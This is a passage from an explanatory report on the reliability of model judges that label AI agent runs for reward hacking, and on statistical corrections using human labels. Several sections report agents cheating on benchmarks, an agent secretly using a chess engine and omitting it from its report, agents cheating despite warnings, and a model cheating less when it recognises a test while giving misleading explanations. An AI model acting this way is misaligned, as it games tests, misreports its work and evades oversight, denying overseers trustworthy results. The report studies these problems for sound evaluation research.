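Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then labelled 1,258 runs. They saw the agent's actions, its final program and the program's score on the hidden data. On average they labelled 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking, and they agreed on 93.6%.

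Raw agreement can be misleading, because two graders who both label nearly everything "honest" will agree most of the time even if they pick their few exceptions at random. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the graders would agree if each assigned labels at random in its usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 55% of the runs and GPT-5.4 flagged 59%, so chance agreement is 0.55 × 0.59 + 0.45 × 0.41, or about 0.51. The graders agreed on 93.6% of the runs, which gives a kappa of about 0.87, close to the published 0.872.

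On the coin-flip task, the judges still agreed on 86.4% of runs, but kappa was only 0.52. One judge flagged 11.7% of these runs and the other flagged 21.0%, so they would have agreed on 72% by chance. Both judges flagged only 41 of the 96 runs that at least one of them flagged.

The coin-flip task is hard to judge because a lucky score can look like cheating. The smallest version has 20 public test rows. If an agent tries 16 independent programs that are no better than chance, the best will score about 70% on those rows on average. Judges have to decide how much of this selection is acceptable. Prasad and colleagues attribute the judges' disagreement to different thresholds for noise.

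To compare the judges with people, they collected 31 human labels without showing the annotators the judges' verdicts. They chose difficult runs, so the results do not estimate accuracy on ordinary ones. After they excluded unclear cases, each judge matched the human label on 19 of 25 runs. The two judges agreed with each other on 23 of the 25, including five where both differed from the human label. As with the panels discussed earlier, a second judge caught few of the first judge's apparent mistakes.

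A third judge, GLM-5.2, came from a developer whose models were not among the agents. It flagged 59.5% of the runs and agreed with the other two judges on 93.5% and 96.4% of them. Favouritism towards a judge's own model family is therefore unlikely to explain the high rate, but all three judges could still make the same mistakes.

BaitBench also made the judges' work unusually easy. Their instructions named the shortcut in each task, which someone auditing ordinary work seldom knows in advance, and the hidden score showed whether a gain held on new data. Among runs that the judges labelled as hacking on the first two tasks, the median error was 1.0 higher on the hidden data than on the public set. For the other runs, the difference was 0.01. Since the judges had seen these scores, Prasad and colleagues call the match between labels and scores a check of coherence, not independent validation.

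### Four judges, four cheating rates

Judges agreed much less on Incident-Arena, where nobody had planted a shortcut for them to look for. Hidden checks decided whether each repair succeeded, and Fu and colleagues used model judges only to look for reward hacking. Each judge gave a run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 or more counted as suspicious, which covered actions such as looking for solution files, and 0.85 or more counted as an exploit. Four judges scored the same 2,272 runs:

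| Judge | Runs flagged at 0.3 or more | Runs flagged at 0.85 or more | Refusals among 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% | 138 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% | 696 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% | 11 |

Using GPT-6 Astra as the judge would give a rate of suspicious behaviour more than four times as high as using Claude Opus 5. Agreement between judges, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.12 to 0.67 across the six pairs.

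Most of this disagreement is about where to set the threshold for cheating. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had a kappa of only 0.20, but their scores put the runs in much the same order (rank correlation 0.85). Astra flagged nearly every run that Opus 5.5 flagged. Given how many runs each flagged, they could have agreed on at most 51.9% of runs, and they agreed on 51.0%. Such judges are more useful for comparing agents than for estimating how often any of them cheats, though a comparison still requires the same judge and threshold throughout.

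Refusals are another source of error. Only about three-quarters of the runs have scores from all four judges, because the model providers' safeguards blocked at least one judge from scoring the rest. If safeguards react to transcripts that look like attacks on a computer system, the missing runs may include some of the worst behaviour. Fu and colleagues say their analysis does not show which judge is most accurate, and that they need more human review to find out.

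### When few runs involve cheating

At the stricter threshold, the judges flagged between 0% and 3.2% of the runs in Incident-Arena. When cheating is this rare, even a good judge produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 2% of runs involve cheating, and that a judge flags 90% of those (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the honest ones (its specificity). In 1,000 runs, there are 20 with cheating, and the judge flags 18. It also flags 49 of the 980 honest runs. It therefore flags 67 runs, or 6.7%, and only 18 of the 67 flags, about 27%, are right. In general,

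share of flags that are right = p · sensitivity / (p · sensitivity + (1 − p)(1 − specificity))

where p is the share of runs that involve cheating.

Catching every cheat would raise the share of correct flags only to 29%. Raising specificity from 0.95 to 0.99 instead would raise it to 65%, because honest runs are so numerous that nearly all the errors are honest runs wrongly flagged as cheating.

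The formula also shows why a judge's record on a benchmark full of cheating can be misleading. If 57% of runs involve cheating, as the judges found in BaitBench, 96% of the same judge's flags are right, even though its error rates haven't changed.

For *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) collected 2,156 episodes in which agents played simple games or controlled simulated robots. Experts labelled which episodes involved reward hacking, agreeing with a kappa of 0.847. The paper's detector, the Evaluator Stress Test, slightly changes features that an agent may be exploiting, such as the physics of a simulation, and treats a reward that disappears as a sign of hacking. Measured against the expert labels, it caught 81.7% of the hacking episodes, and 78.4% of the episodes it flagged were hacking.

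Hacking was common in this collection, with rates from 17.8% to 26.4% depending on the training algorithm. If the overall rate was about 22%, the detector wrongly flagged around 6% of the honest episodes. If only 2% of episodes had involved hacking and the error rates were the same, about a fifth of its flags would be right.

Akter and colleagues also tested a version for language models on 1,200 human-labelled cases and report that 74.2% of its flags were right. That figure equals the best result among their eight combinations of task and judge, which average about 72%.

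OpenTools' news summary *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a similar result for models that audit agents' logs. The models caught about 98% of reward hacking, but they raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches of misbehaviour, so about 40% of their flags were correct.

A developer can have people review the flagged runs, which removes false alarms if the reviewers are accurate. But reviewers who expect false alarms may dismiss real cases. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes nearly making this mistake with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model's explanations made the few flagged runs look like errors by the automatic grader. On closer inspection, the numbers in its explanations differed from those in its code, and the flags were right.

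Reviewing the flagged runs also cannot reveal the cheating that the judge missed. In the example, 2 of the 933 unflagged runs involve cheating. A reviewer would have to read about 725 unflagged runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two.

This matters for reports that the newest agents hardly cheat. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker lists the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 private scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate for Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon was 8.0%.

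The rate of 0.8% limits how many false alarms there can have been, whether people or models assigned the labels. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 would have flagged about 5% of runs even for an agent that never cheated, so the labels on Astra's runs must have been more specific than that. The labels could still have missed much of the cheating. If they caught only half of it, the true rate is twice as high. If newer models cheat in ways that are harder to recognise, their measured rates can fall even if they cheat just as often. Only a check of the newer models' unflagged runs could rule this out.

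The lowest rates may also depend on very few runs. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, a rate of 0.8% would be one run out of 125.

### Disputes over what counts as cheating

Two graders can agree on everything an agent did and still disagree about whether it cheated. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the agent broke a written rule or understood what was expected. It reasons that a test may not measure the intended ability when an agent solves it in an unintended way, and that counting such solutions as successes puts models that keep to the intended method at a disadvantage.

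This definition is better suited to checking whether a score is valid than to finding out whether an agent would knowingly break a rule. In BaitBench, for example, the basic instructions asked for the lowest possible error and did not forbid using a row's source. Statisticians routinely estimate a separate offset for each known group, so an agent that did the same might reasonably have thought it was doing good work. The judges could still label the run as hacking, because they were told to include ordinary optimisation that ended up fitting the wrong target.

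The instructions forbade agents to use the labels in the public test set except through the evaluator. On the coin-flip task, agents often used them directly anyway to choose between programs. The judges did not count this in itself as hacking if the final program contained no trace of it and scored near chance on the hidden data. Breaking a stated rule was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a run to count as hacking.

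Prasad and colleagues repeated the runs with a rule against leaked data, duplicates and overlapping sources. The average hacking rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%, but GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. Unclear instructions may therefore explain much of GPT-5.4's hacking, but less of the other agents'.

Chess has produced a sharper dispute. Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, told models to win against a chess engine, a program that plays far better than they do. Some of the models often hacked the game instead of playing it. In November 2026, Hoang, in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a later version of the experiment with GPT-6 Astra. The prompt said the test measured "your ability to play chess", and a strong engine was available on the same machine. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and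 drawing one, and never mentioned it in its final report.

Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short definition: the capacity to perform a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition did not mention engines or tools. Over five games, Astra read the definition at the start of each game, never used the engine, and lost every game.

To find a shorter wording, Hoang tried 41 prompts three times each and tested each of the five most promising in ten new games. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten. With a linked file that said only "Your own knowledge", it was three in ten. Using new games avoids most of the winner's curse described earlier.

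Hoang concludes that the original result is weak evidence that Astra knowingly broke a rule, since a model trained to use tools might count the tools as part of its ability. The experiment supports this but doesn't settle what the model had understood, because an agent that had guessed the rule and ignored it might also obey once someone stated it. Astra's silence about the engine fits either reading, since an agent that thought the engine was allowed had no particular reason to mention it.

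By NIST's definition, all 20 original games involved cheating, because the evaluator wanted to measure Astra's chess ability but measured the engine's instead. Hoang also accepts that a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the model should choose its own moves. In a reply to the post, Brendan Long objects that Hoang could try many wordings and see which one worked, but users have to know beforehand that the agent will do what they meant.

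Clear instructions don't always stop cheating, either. Kouremetis told the models to solve the cybersecurity tasks legitimately and not to search the web for solutions. The strictest prompt also listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more with a warning than without one. That last result is uncertain because each model attempted each task only once per prompt.

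A single yes-or-no label hides these differences. Graders could record separately whether the solution defeated the purpose of the test, whether the agent broke a stated rule, and whether it disclosed what it had done. They would then label Astra's first 20 games yes, no and no, and people who disagree about what counts as "cheating" could still use the labels.

### Agents that recognise a test

A correct label on a transcript can still mislead a developer about how the agent will behave in ordinary use, because some agents behave differently when they recognise a test. In November 2026, peralice took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes cheated and added a sentence to the start of the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls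 the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and used one especially telling change to the prompt, and the prompts in real tests seldom include such a plain statement.

The two rates would differ by a factor of five even if every label in this experiment were correct. Even the 34% may underestimate cheating in ordinary use, because the model may recognise some tests without being told. If it recognised 40% of the runs without the added sentence as tests, and cheated in 7% of those, it must have cheated in 52% of the rest to produce 34% overall. That would be close to Fable 5.1's rate.

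Nobody has measured how often Fable 5.2 recognised that particular test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for the closely related Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal states during simulated audits, and a judge model scored how far awareness of being tested influenced the tested model's actions. The judge linked this awareness to a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures are also based on a judge's labels, and they don't show whether the choices became better or worse. cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for not reporting how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

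Comparing the same task with and without a cue, as peralice did, measures part of that change. Another approach is using tasks that do not look like traps. Fable 5.2 cheated on a public programming task with known scoring flaws. It moved work outside the part of the program that the test measured and tailored its solution to the test data. This was only one task, and its target score had been raised to make honest success difficult, so the result does not give a general rate of cheating.

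Recognising tests may also change how agents rank. On peralice's own benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. On Gray Swan's scenarios, both models cheated at the same rate, 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The two sets of tasks differ in many ways, so recognition is only one possible explanation. But if one set looks more like a test, an agent that recognises tests can appear much more honest than its rival only on that set, even if the graders label every run correctly.

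## Correcting model labels with a small set of human labels

Human labels usually cost more than model labels, but the difference depends on the task. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, each human label cost 8.3 cents and each GPT-5.2 label cost 0.1 cents. The gap was much smaller in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), where crowdworkers labelled each example three times for a total of £0.41, and GPT-5.2 Pro would have cost an estimated $0.36 per example.

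Careless raters raise the cost of human labels. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) paid crowdworkers $0.41 per example but discarded the work of 23 of its 41 workers, so each usable example cost $0.93. Specialists cost far more: in *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) assume $500 an hour for an oncologist and five minutes per label, or about $42 per label.

| | Lay raters | Experts | One strong judge | Panel of judges |
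|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per label | $0.08–$0.93 | Up to about $42 | $0.001–$0.36 | Sum of its members' prices |
| Speed | Days for a few thousand | Slow, and few are available | Seconds to minutes each, at any hour | The same, if run in parallel |
| Repeatability | Raters often disagree | Experts also disagree | High with a fixed model and prompt | Slightly higher |
| Expertise | General | Specialist | Broad but uneven | Little better than its best member |
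| Typical errors | Accepting plausible mistakes | Reading a criterion differently | Favouring length and format, missing subtle mistakes | Mistakes that its members share |
| Independence from the proxy | High, unless ratings also train the policy | High | Low if it resembles the training judge | Somewhat higher than for one judge |

Researchers often compromise by having a model judge label thousands of outputs and people label a few hundred. They use the outputs with both kinds of label as a calibration set to estimate how the judge's verdicts differ from human ones and to correct its score.

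### Two ways to correct a score

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for screening tests that misdiagnose some patients, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for judges. It reverses the error equation introduced earlier, in which the measured score equals (1 − specificity) + J · θ, where θ is the true share of good outputs. Subtracting the first term and dividing by J gives

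θ = (measured score + specificity − 1) / J

For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, J is 0.70. If the judge accepts 0.48 of a policy's outputs, the corrected score is (0.48 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.40.

The Rogan–Gladen correction needs the judge's verdicts on many current outputs, plus a calibration set with enough good outputs to estimate sensitivity and enough bad ones to estimate specificity. The calibration set can come from another policy if the judge's error rates are the same on both policies' outputs.

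Prediction-powered inference measures the average difference between human and judge labels and adds it to the judge's score, without estimating the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge accepts 48% of 10,000 outputs. People label 200 other outputs from the same policy, chosen at random, and accept 39% of them, while the judge accepts 47% of the same 200. The human rate is 8 points lower, so the corrected score is 48% − 8 points, or 40%. People must label a random sample of the outputs under evaluation, because the difference depends on what fraction of the outputs are good.

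Both methods fit one formula:

corrected score = human score on the calibration set + λ · (judge's score on the other outputs − judge's score on the calibration set)

The weight λ determines how much the judge's labels count. With λ = 0 the researcher uses only the human labels, and λ = 1 gives the calculation above. PPI++, a tuned version, uses the λ that gives the most precise result. Fiedler shows that λ = 1/J gives the Rogan–Gladen correction.

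The choice makes a large difference to the number of human labels. For the judge above and a policy with 40% good outputs, these are the numbers needed for a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5 points, assuming unlimited judge labels and a random calibration sample from the same policy:

| Method | λ | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 369 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 236 |
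| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.67 | 195 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.43 | 414 |

Here, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than using the human labels alone. Its large weight also multiplies the random variation in the judge's verdicts. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even untuned prediction-powered inference has smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples.

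Lee and colleagues' results imply that, for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, the Rogan–Gladen correction can beat human labels alone only when J is above about 0.71. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 calibration labels produce an interval narrower than 0.1, but this is too optimistic as a general guide. In the example, the judge accepts 30% of outputs and has a specificity of 0.70, so the corrected score is zero and the half of the interval that would lie below zero is cut off.

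### Reusing old error rates

The main advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that a researcher can reuse the calibration set when the share of good outputs changes. Suppose true quality falls from 0.40 to 0.30 and the judge's error rates stay constant, so its score falls from 0.48 to 0.41. Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates gives (0.41 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.30, which is correct. Prediction-powered inference with the old 8-point difference gives 0.33.

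Lee and colleagues assume that error rates carry over because researchers usually keep the same judge and prompt. The policy-dependent errors described earlier violate this assumption.

In the earlier example where specificity drops to 0.65, the gold score rises from 0.48 to 0.515 while true quality falls from 0.40 to 0.30. A researcher who measured error rates only on the starting model would correct the two scores as follows:

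- before training: (0.48 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.40
- after training: (0.515 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.45

The correction divides the rise by J, so a false rise of 3.5 points becomes one of 5 points. In general, if specificity has dropped by s since calibration, the corrected score is too high by (1 − θ) · s / J, which here is 0.70 × 0.15 / 0.70 = 0.15. If J had originally been 0.35, the error would be twice as large. Prediction-powered inference with old labels also gives a rise, to 0.435, but doesn't enlarge it.

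Fresh human labels on the trained policy's outputs solve the problem by giving the current specificity, 0.65, and the current J, 0.55. The corrected score is then (0.515 + 0.65 − 1) / 0.55 = 0.30.

Fiedler found the same failure on real data. In the biology comparison described earlier, Mistral Large's labels wrongly put Gemma 3 12B behind Qwen 2.5 7B by 12.7 points. Correcting both models' scores with one set of error rates widened this false deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the same correction widened the deficit from 11.5 points to 21.8.

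Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the Rogan–Gladen interval then ranged from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Tuned prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points when the true lead was 4.8, and most of its intervals excluded the true lead. The overestimate was similar with both judges, so it may have come from an unrepresentative set of human-labelled questions.

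Fiedler recommends estimating J separately on each model's answers and checking whether the two values differ. In biology they clearly did, since Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The check was less helpful in mathematics, where the true difference between the models was only 0.3 points. The interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. When two models are almost equally good, a difference in error rates too small to detect can still make the comparison misleading.

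The check also requires many human labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in specificity from 0.80 to 0.65, a researcher needs about 135 bad outputs from each checkpoint. People have to label about 420 outputs to find that many. With about 445 fresh labels, split between the checkpoints, tuned prediction-powered inference has the same chance of detecting the fall in quality itself. In this example, the researcher may as well skip the check and renew the calibration set.

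### Why a weak judge saves at most half the labels

People still have to measure how a judge errs, however many outputs it labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

Let ρ be the correlation between the human and judge verdicts on the same outputs. The judge's verdicts can account for at most a share ρ² of the variation in the human ones, and only human labels can reveal the rest. Even with unlimited judge labels, a researcher therefore needs at least (1 − ρ²) times as many human labels as without a judge for the same precision. Dorner and colleagues show that tuned prediction-powered inference reaches this bound, and that no other unbiased method based on random samples of yes/no verdicts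 can beat it.

They then prove that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model and is right at least half the time. For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge is right about 90% of the answers. The judge achieves the highest ρ² if it never accepts a wrong answer. It then rejects the 10% of answers that are wrong and another 10% that are right, so half of its rejections are mistakes. This gives a ρ² of 0.44, so the judge replaces at most 44% of the human labels. As both accuracies approach 100%, this maximum rises towards one half.

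Other patterns of error are worse. If the judge accepts every wrong answer and also rejects some right ones, ρ² is at most one ninth. This happens when a classifier grades a strictly better classifier on yes/no questions by comparing the better one's answers with its own, because it makes all the mistakes the better one makes.

A judge's rate of agreement with people is therefore a poor predictor of how many human labels it can save. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that accepts every output agrees with people on 95% of them, but its verdicts contain no information about which outputs are bad.

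The limit does not apply when the judge is more accurate than the model. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge making half as many mistakes as the model could in principle cut the number of human labels needed to a quarter. Such a judge is most plausible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when developers have enough data to train a specialised grader. The limit also does not apply to the starting policy in the running example, because only 40% of its outputs are good while the judge is right on 84% of them, but the best correction still saves only 47% of the labels. On the trained policy, where the judge's specificity is 0.65, it saves 25%.

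Their experiments also rarely saved more than half of the human labels. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, yes/no judging did so only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for experts comparing chatbot replies, the savings sometimes approached but never reached half. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts increased the savings slightly.

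A judge that is weaker overall could still be stronger on some kinds of question, so correcting each kind separately might save more gold labels. This seldom happened on MMLU. When Claude graded GPT-4, correction could have saved more than half of the gold labels in only 6 of 57 subjects, although Claude was the stronger model.

The proof covers only unbiased methods. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept a small bias in exchange for less random error. Their method estimates the policy's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and restricts the error rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were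 scarce.

### Bias that comparisons cannot reveal

A judge's yes/no verdicts cannot be corrected from patterns in the verdicts alone, without any human labels, because many combinations of true quality and judge error produce the same acceptance rate. For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 would have an acceptance rate of 0.515 if true quality were 0.45 and its specificity 0.80, or if true quality were 0.30 and its specificity 0.65.

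Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove a similar result for judges that compare two answers. Researchers often correct such judges by adding a term for length to the Bradley–Terry formula. The judge's probability of preferring answer A to answer B then depends on

(quality of A − quality of B) + c · (length of A − length of B)

plus a constant for any preference for the answer shown first. The coefficient c is supposed to capture the judge's bias towards length. But if we add δ times its length to every answer's quality and subtract δ from c, the two changes cancel and every predicted verdict stays the same. If a judge prefers long answers, its comparisons cannot tell us whether long answers are better or the judge simply likes length.

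More comparisons do not help estimate c. Xu and colleagues tried different values of c on 48 sets of real verdicts and re-estimated the answers' qualities each time. The fit to the data did not change, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. Software still reports a value for c, but only because the researcher has to add an assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated.

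The correction works well when the assumption is right. In artificial tests where length had nothing to do with quality, it raised the share of best answers that Llama 3.1 8B found from 50% to 82%. But on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries where people tended to rate longer ones higher, the correction reduced the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%.

If answers grow longer during training, a researcher who subtracts a length effect from the gold score may be removing either the judge's bias or real improvement, and can't tell which from the judge's verdicts alone.

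One solution is to show the judge a short and a long version of the same content. Quality then cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the effect of length. This let Xu and colleagues estimate c, and more comparisons made the estimate more precise. The method depends on both versions being equally good. They ensured this by adding phrases with no content, but in ordinary writing such padding may make an answer worse.

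The other solution is a small set of trusted comparisons from people or a strong judge. Xu and colleagues apply the length correction only if the corrected scores agree with these comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With 10 or more comparisons, this rule never led to a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. The trials reused only 60 sets of answers, so the true failure rate per set could be as high as 6%. The rule allowed only 34% of useful corrections with 10 comparisons and 59% with 40.

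Some judges may not need the correction. The bias was strong in cheap models such as GPT-4o-mini, which preferred the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time. Most of the leading models found all the best answers without correction, though Xu and colleagues tested each on only one to three sets.

### Spending a labelling budget

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) works out what share of outputs people should label when a judge labels all of them. The answer depends on the price of each kind of label, on the variance V of the human labels, and on M, the average squared difference between human and judge labels. For yes/no labels, M is simply the rate of disagreement. If people label a random share p, the cost per output is the judge's price plus p times the human price, and the variance per output is V + (1/p − 1) · M. Minimising the product of the two gives

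p = √[(judge's price / human price) · M / (V − M)]

For the starting policy in the running example, V is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 and M is 0.16. At the prices for TikTok comments, people should label about 16% of outputs. With an oncologist at $42 and a judge at $0.36, the share is 13%.

If the formula gives a value above 1, or M is at least as large as V, the researcher should use only human labels. M exceeds V on the trained policy's outputs, where V is 0.21 and M has risen to 0.275. This rule applies to untuned prediction-powered inference, and the tuned version would still benefit somewhat from the judge. Using only human labels can also be cheaper when the judge's price is close to the crowdworkers' price. At $0.36 for the judge and $0.55 (about £0.41) for the crowdworkers, the formula gives a value above 1 even for the starting policy.

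In a training run, researchers also have to choose which checkpoints to label. Suppose a researcher can afford 600 human labels for a run with 30 checkpoints. If people label 20 outputs at each checkpoint, the difference between the first and last checkpoints has a standard error of about 0.12 after the best correction, which is too large to detect a fall from 0.40 to 0.30. If they instead label 300 outputs at each of those two checkpoints, the standard error is about 0.03. The judge is less reliable on outputs from the last checkpoint, but the best split still gives that checkpoint only about 53% of the labels. The 600 labels cost about $560 at $0.93 each and about $25,000 at $42 each.

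Human labels for only the first and last checkpoints would not show that a policy improved and then declined to where it started, so at least one checkpoint in between is also worth labelling. The researcher can choose it in advance, because the judge's curve is an unreliable guide to which one to label. If that curve does have a peak, labelling the peak checkpoint on fresh prompts avoids the winner's curse.

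Within a checkpoint, random sampling is hard to improve on. Lee and colleagues suggest choosing how many good and bad outputs to label when using Rogan–Gladen, but in the running example, the best mix would need only about 2% fewer labels than a random sample.

Unell and colleagues choose a set of outputs on which the judge agrees with other models about as closely as it does over the whole collection. They use people's labels on these outputs to estimate how well the judge's scores correlate with human ones. On average, their method needed 32.5% fewer labels than random sampling for the same accuracy. In one medical case, it needed 25 labels instead of 50, saving an estimated $1,042. However, it did better than random sampling in only 54% of individual trials. Because it relies on other models to choose the outputs, it may also miss mistakes that all the models share. Correlation alone does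 not give the error rates needed to correct a gold score.

### When the human labels are wrong

These corrections estimate the score that the same people would give if they labelled every output. Lee and colleagues make this explicit by treating human evaluation as the truth and assuming that raters have resolved any disagreements. A confidence interval for the corrected score accounts for sampling error, but not for the raters' mistakes.

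Random rater mistakes make the corrected change smaller than the true change. If each rater errs on 17% of outputs, as the agreement rates in the summarisation study suggest, a true fall from 0.40 to 0.30 appears as a fall from 0.43 to 0.37 after correction. If raters become easier to fool as training proceeds, the corrected score can even rise while true quality falls. The student programmers described earlier accepted 30% of wrong programs before training and 48% after. If similar raters provided fresh labels at both checkpoints and accepted 90% of good outputs each time, the corrected score would rise from 0.54 to 0.61 as true quality fell from 0.40 to 0.30. Adding judge labels only narrows the confidence interval around these wrong values.

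Experts can correct lay raters the way lay raters correct a judge, by labelling a random subset of the same outputs. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit also applies here. If a majority vote of crowdworkers is less accurate than the policy, even unlimited crowdworker labels can replace at most half of the expert labels.

Paying more for each label can therefore lower the total cost. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, locally recruited students cost $0.69 per example and were right 81% of the time. Crowdworkers cost $0.41 before discards and were right about 69% of the time, as inferred from the study's cost per correct label. If the task had two equally common answers, J would be about 0.62 for the students and 0.37 for the crowdworkers. By the 1/J² rule explained earlier, the crowdworkers would have to label nearly three times as many examples to detect the same change, which would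 cost about two-thirds more in total.
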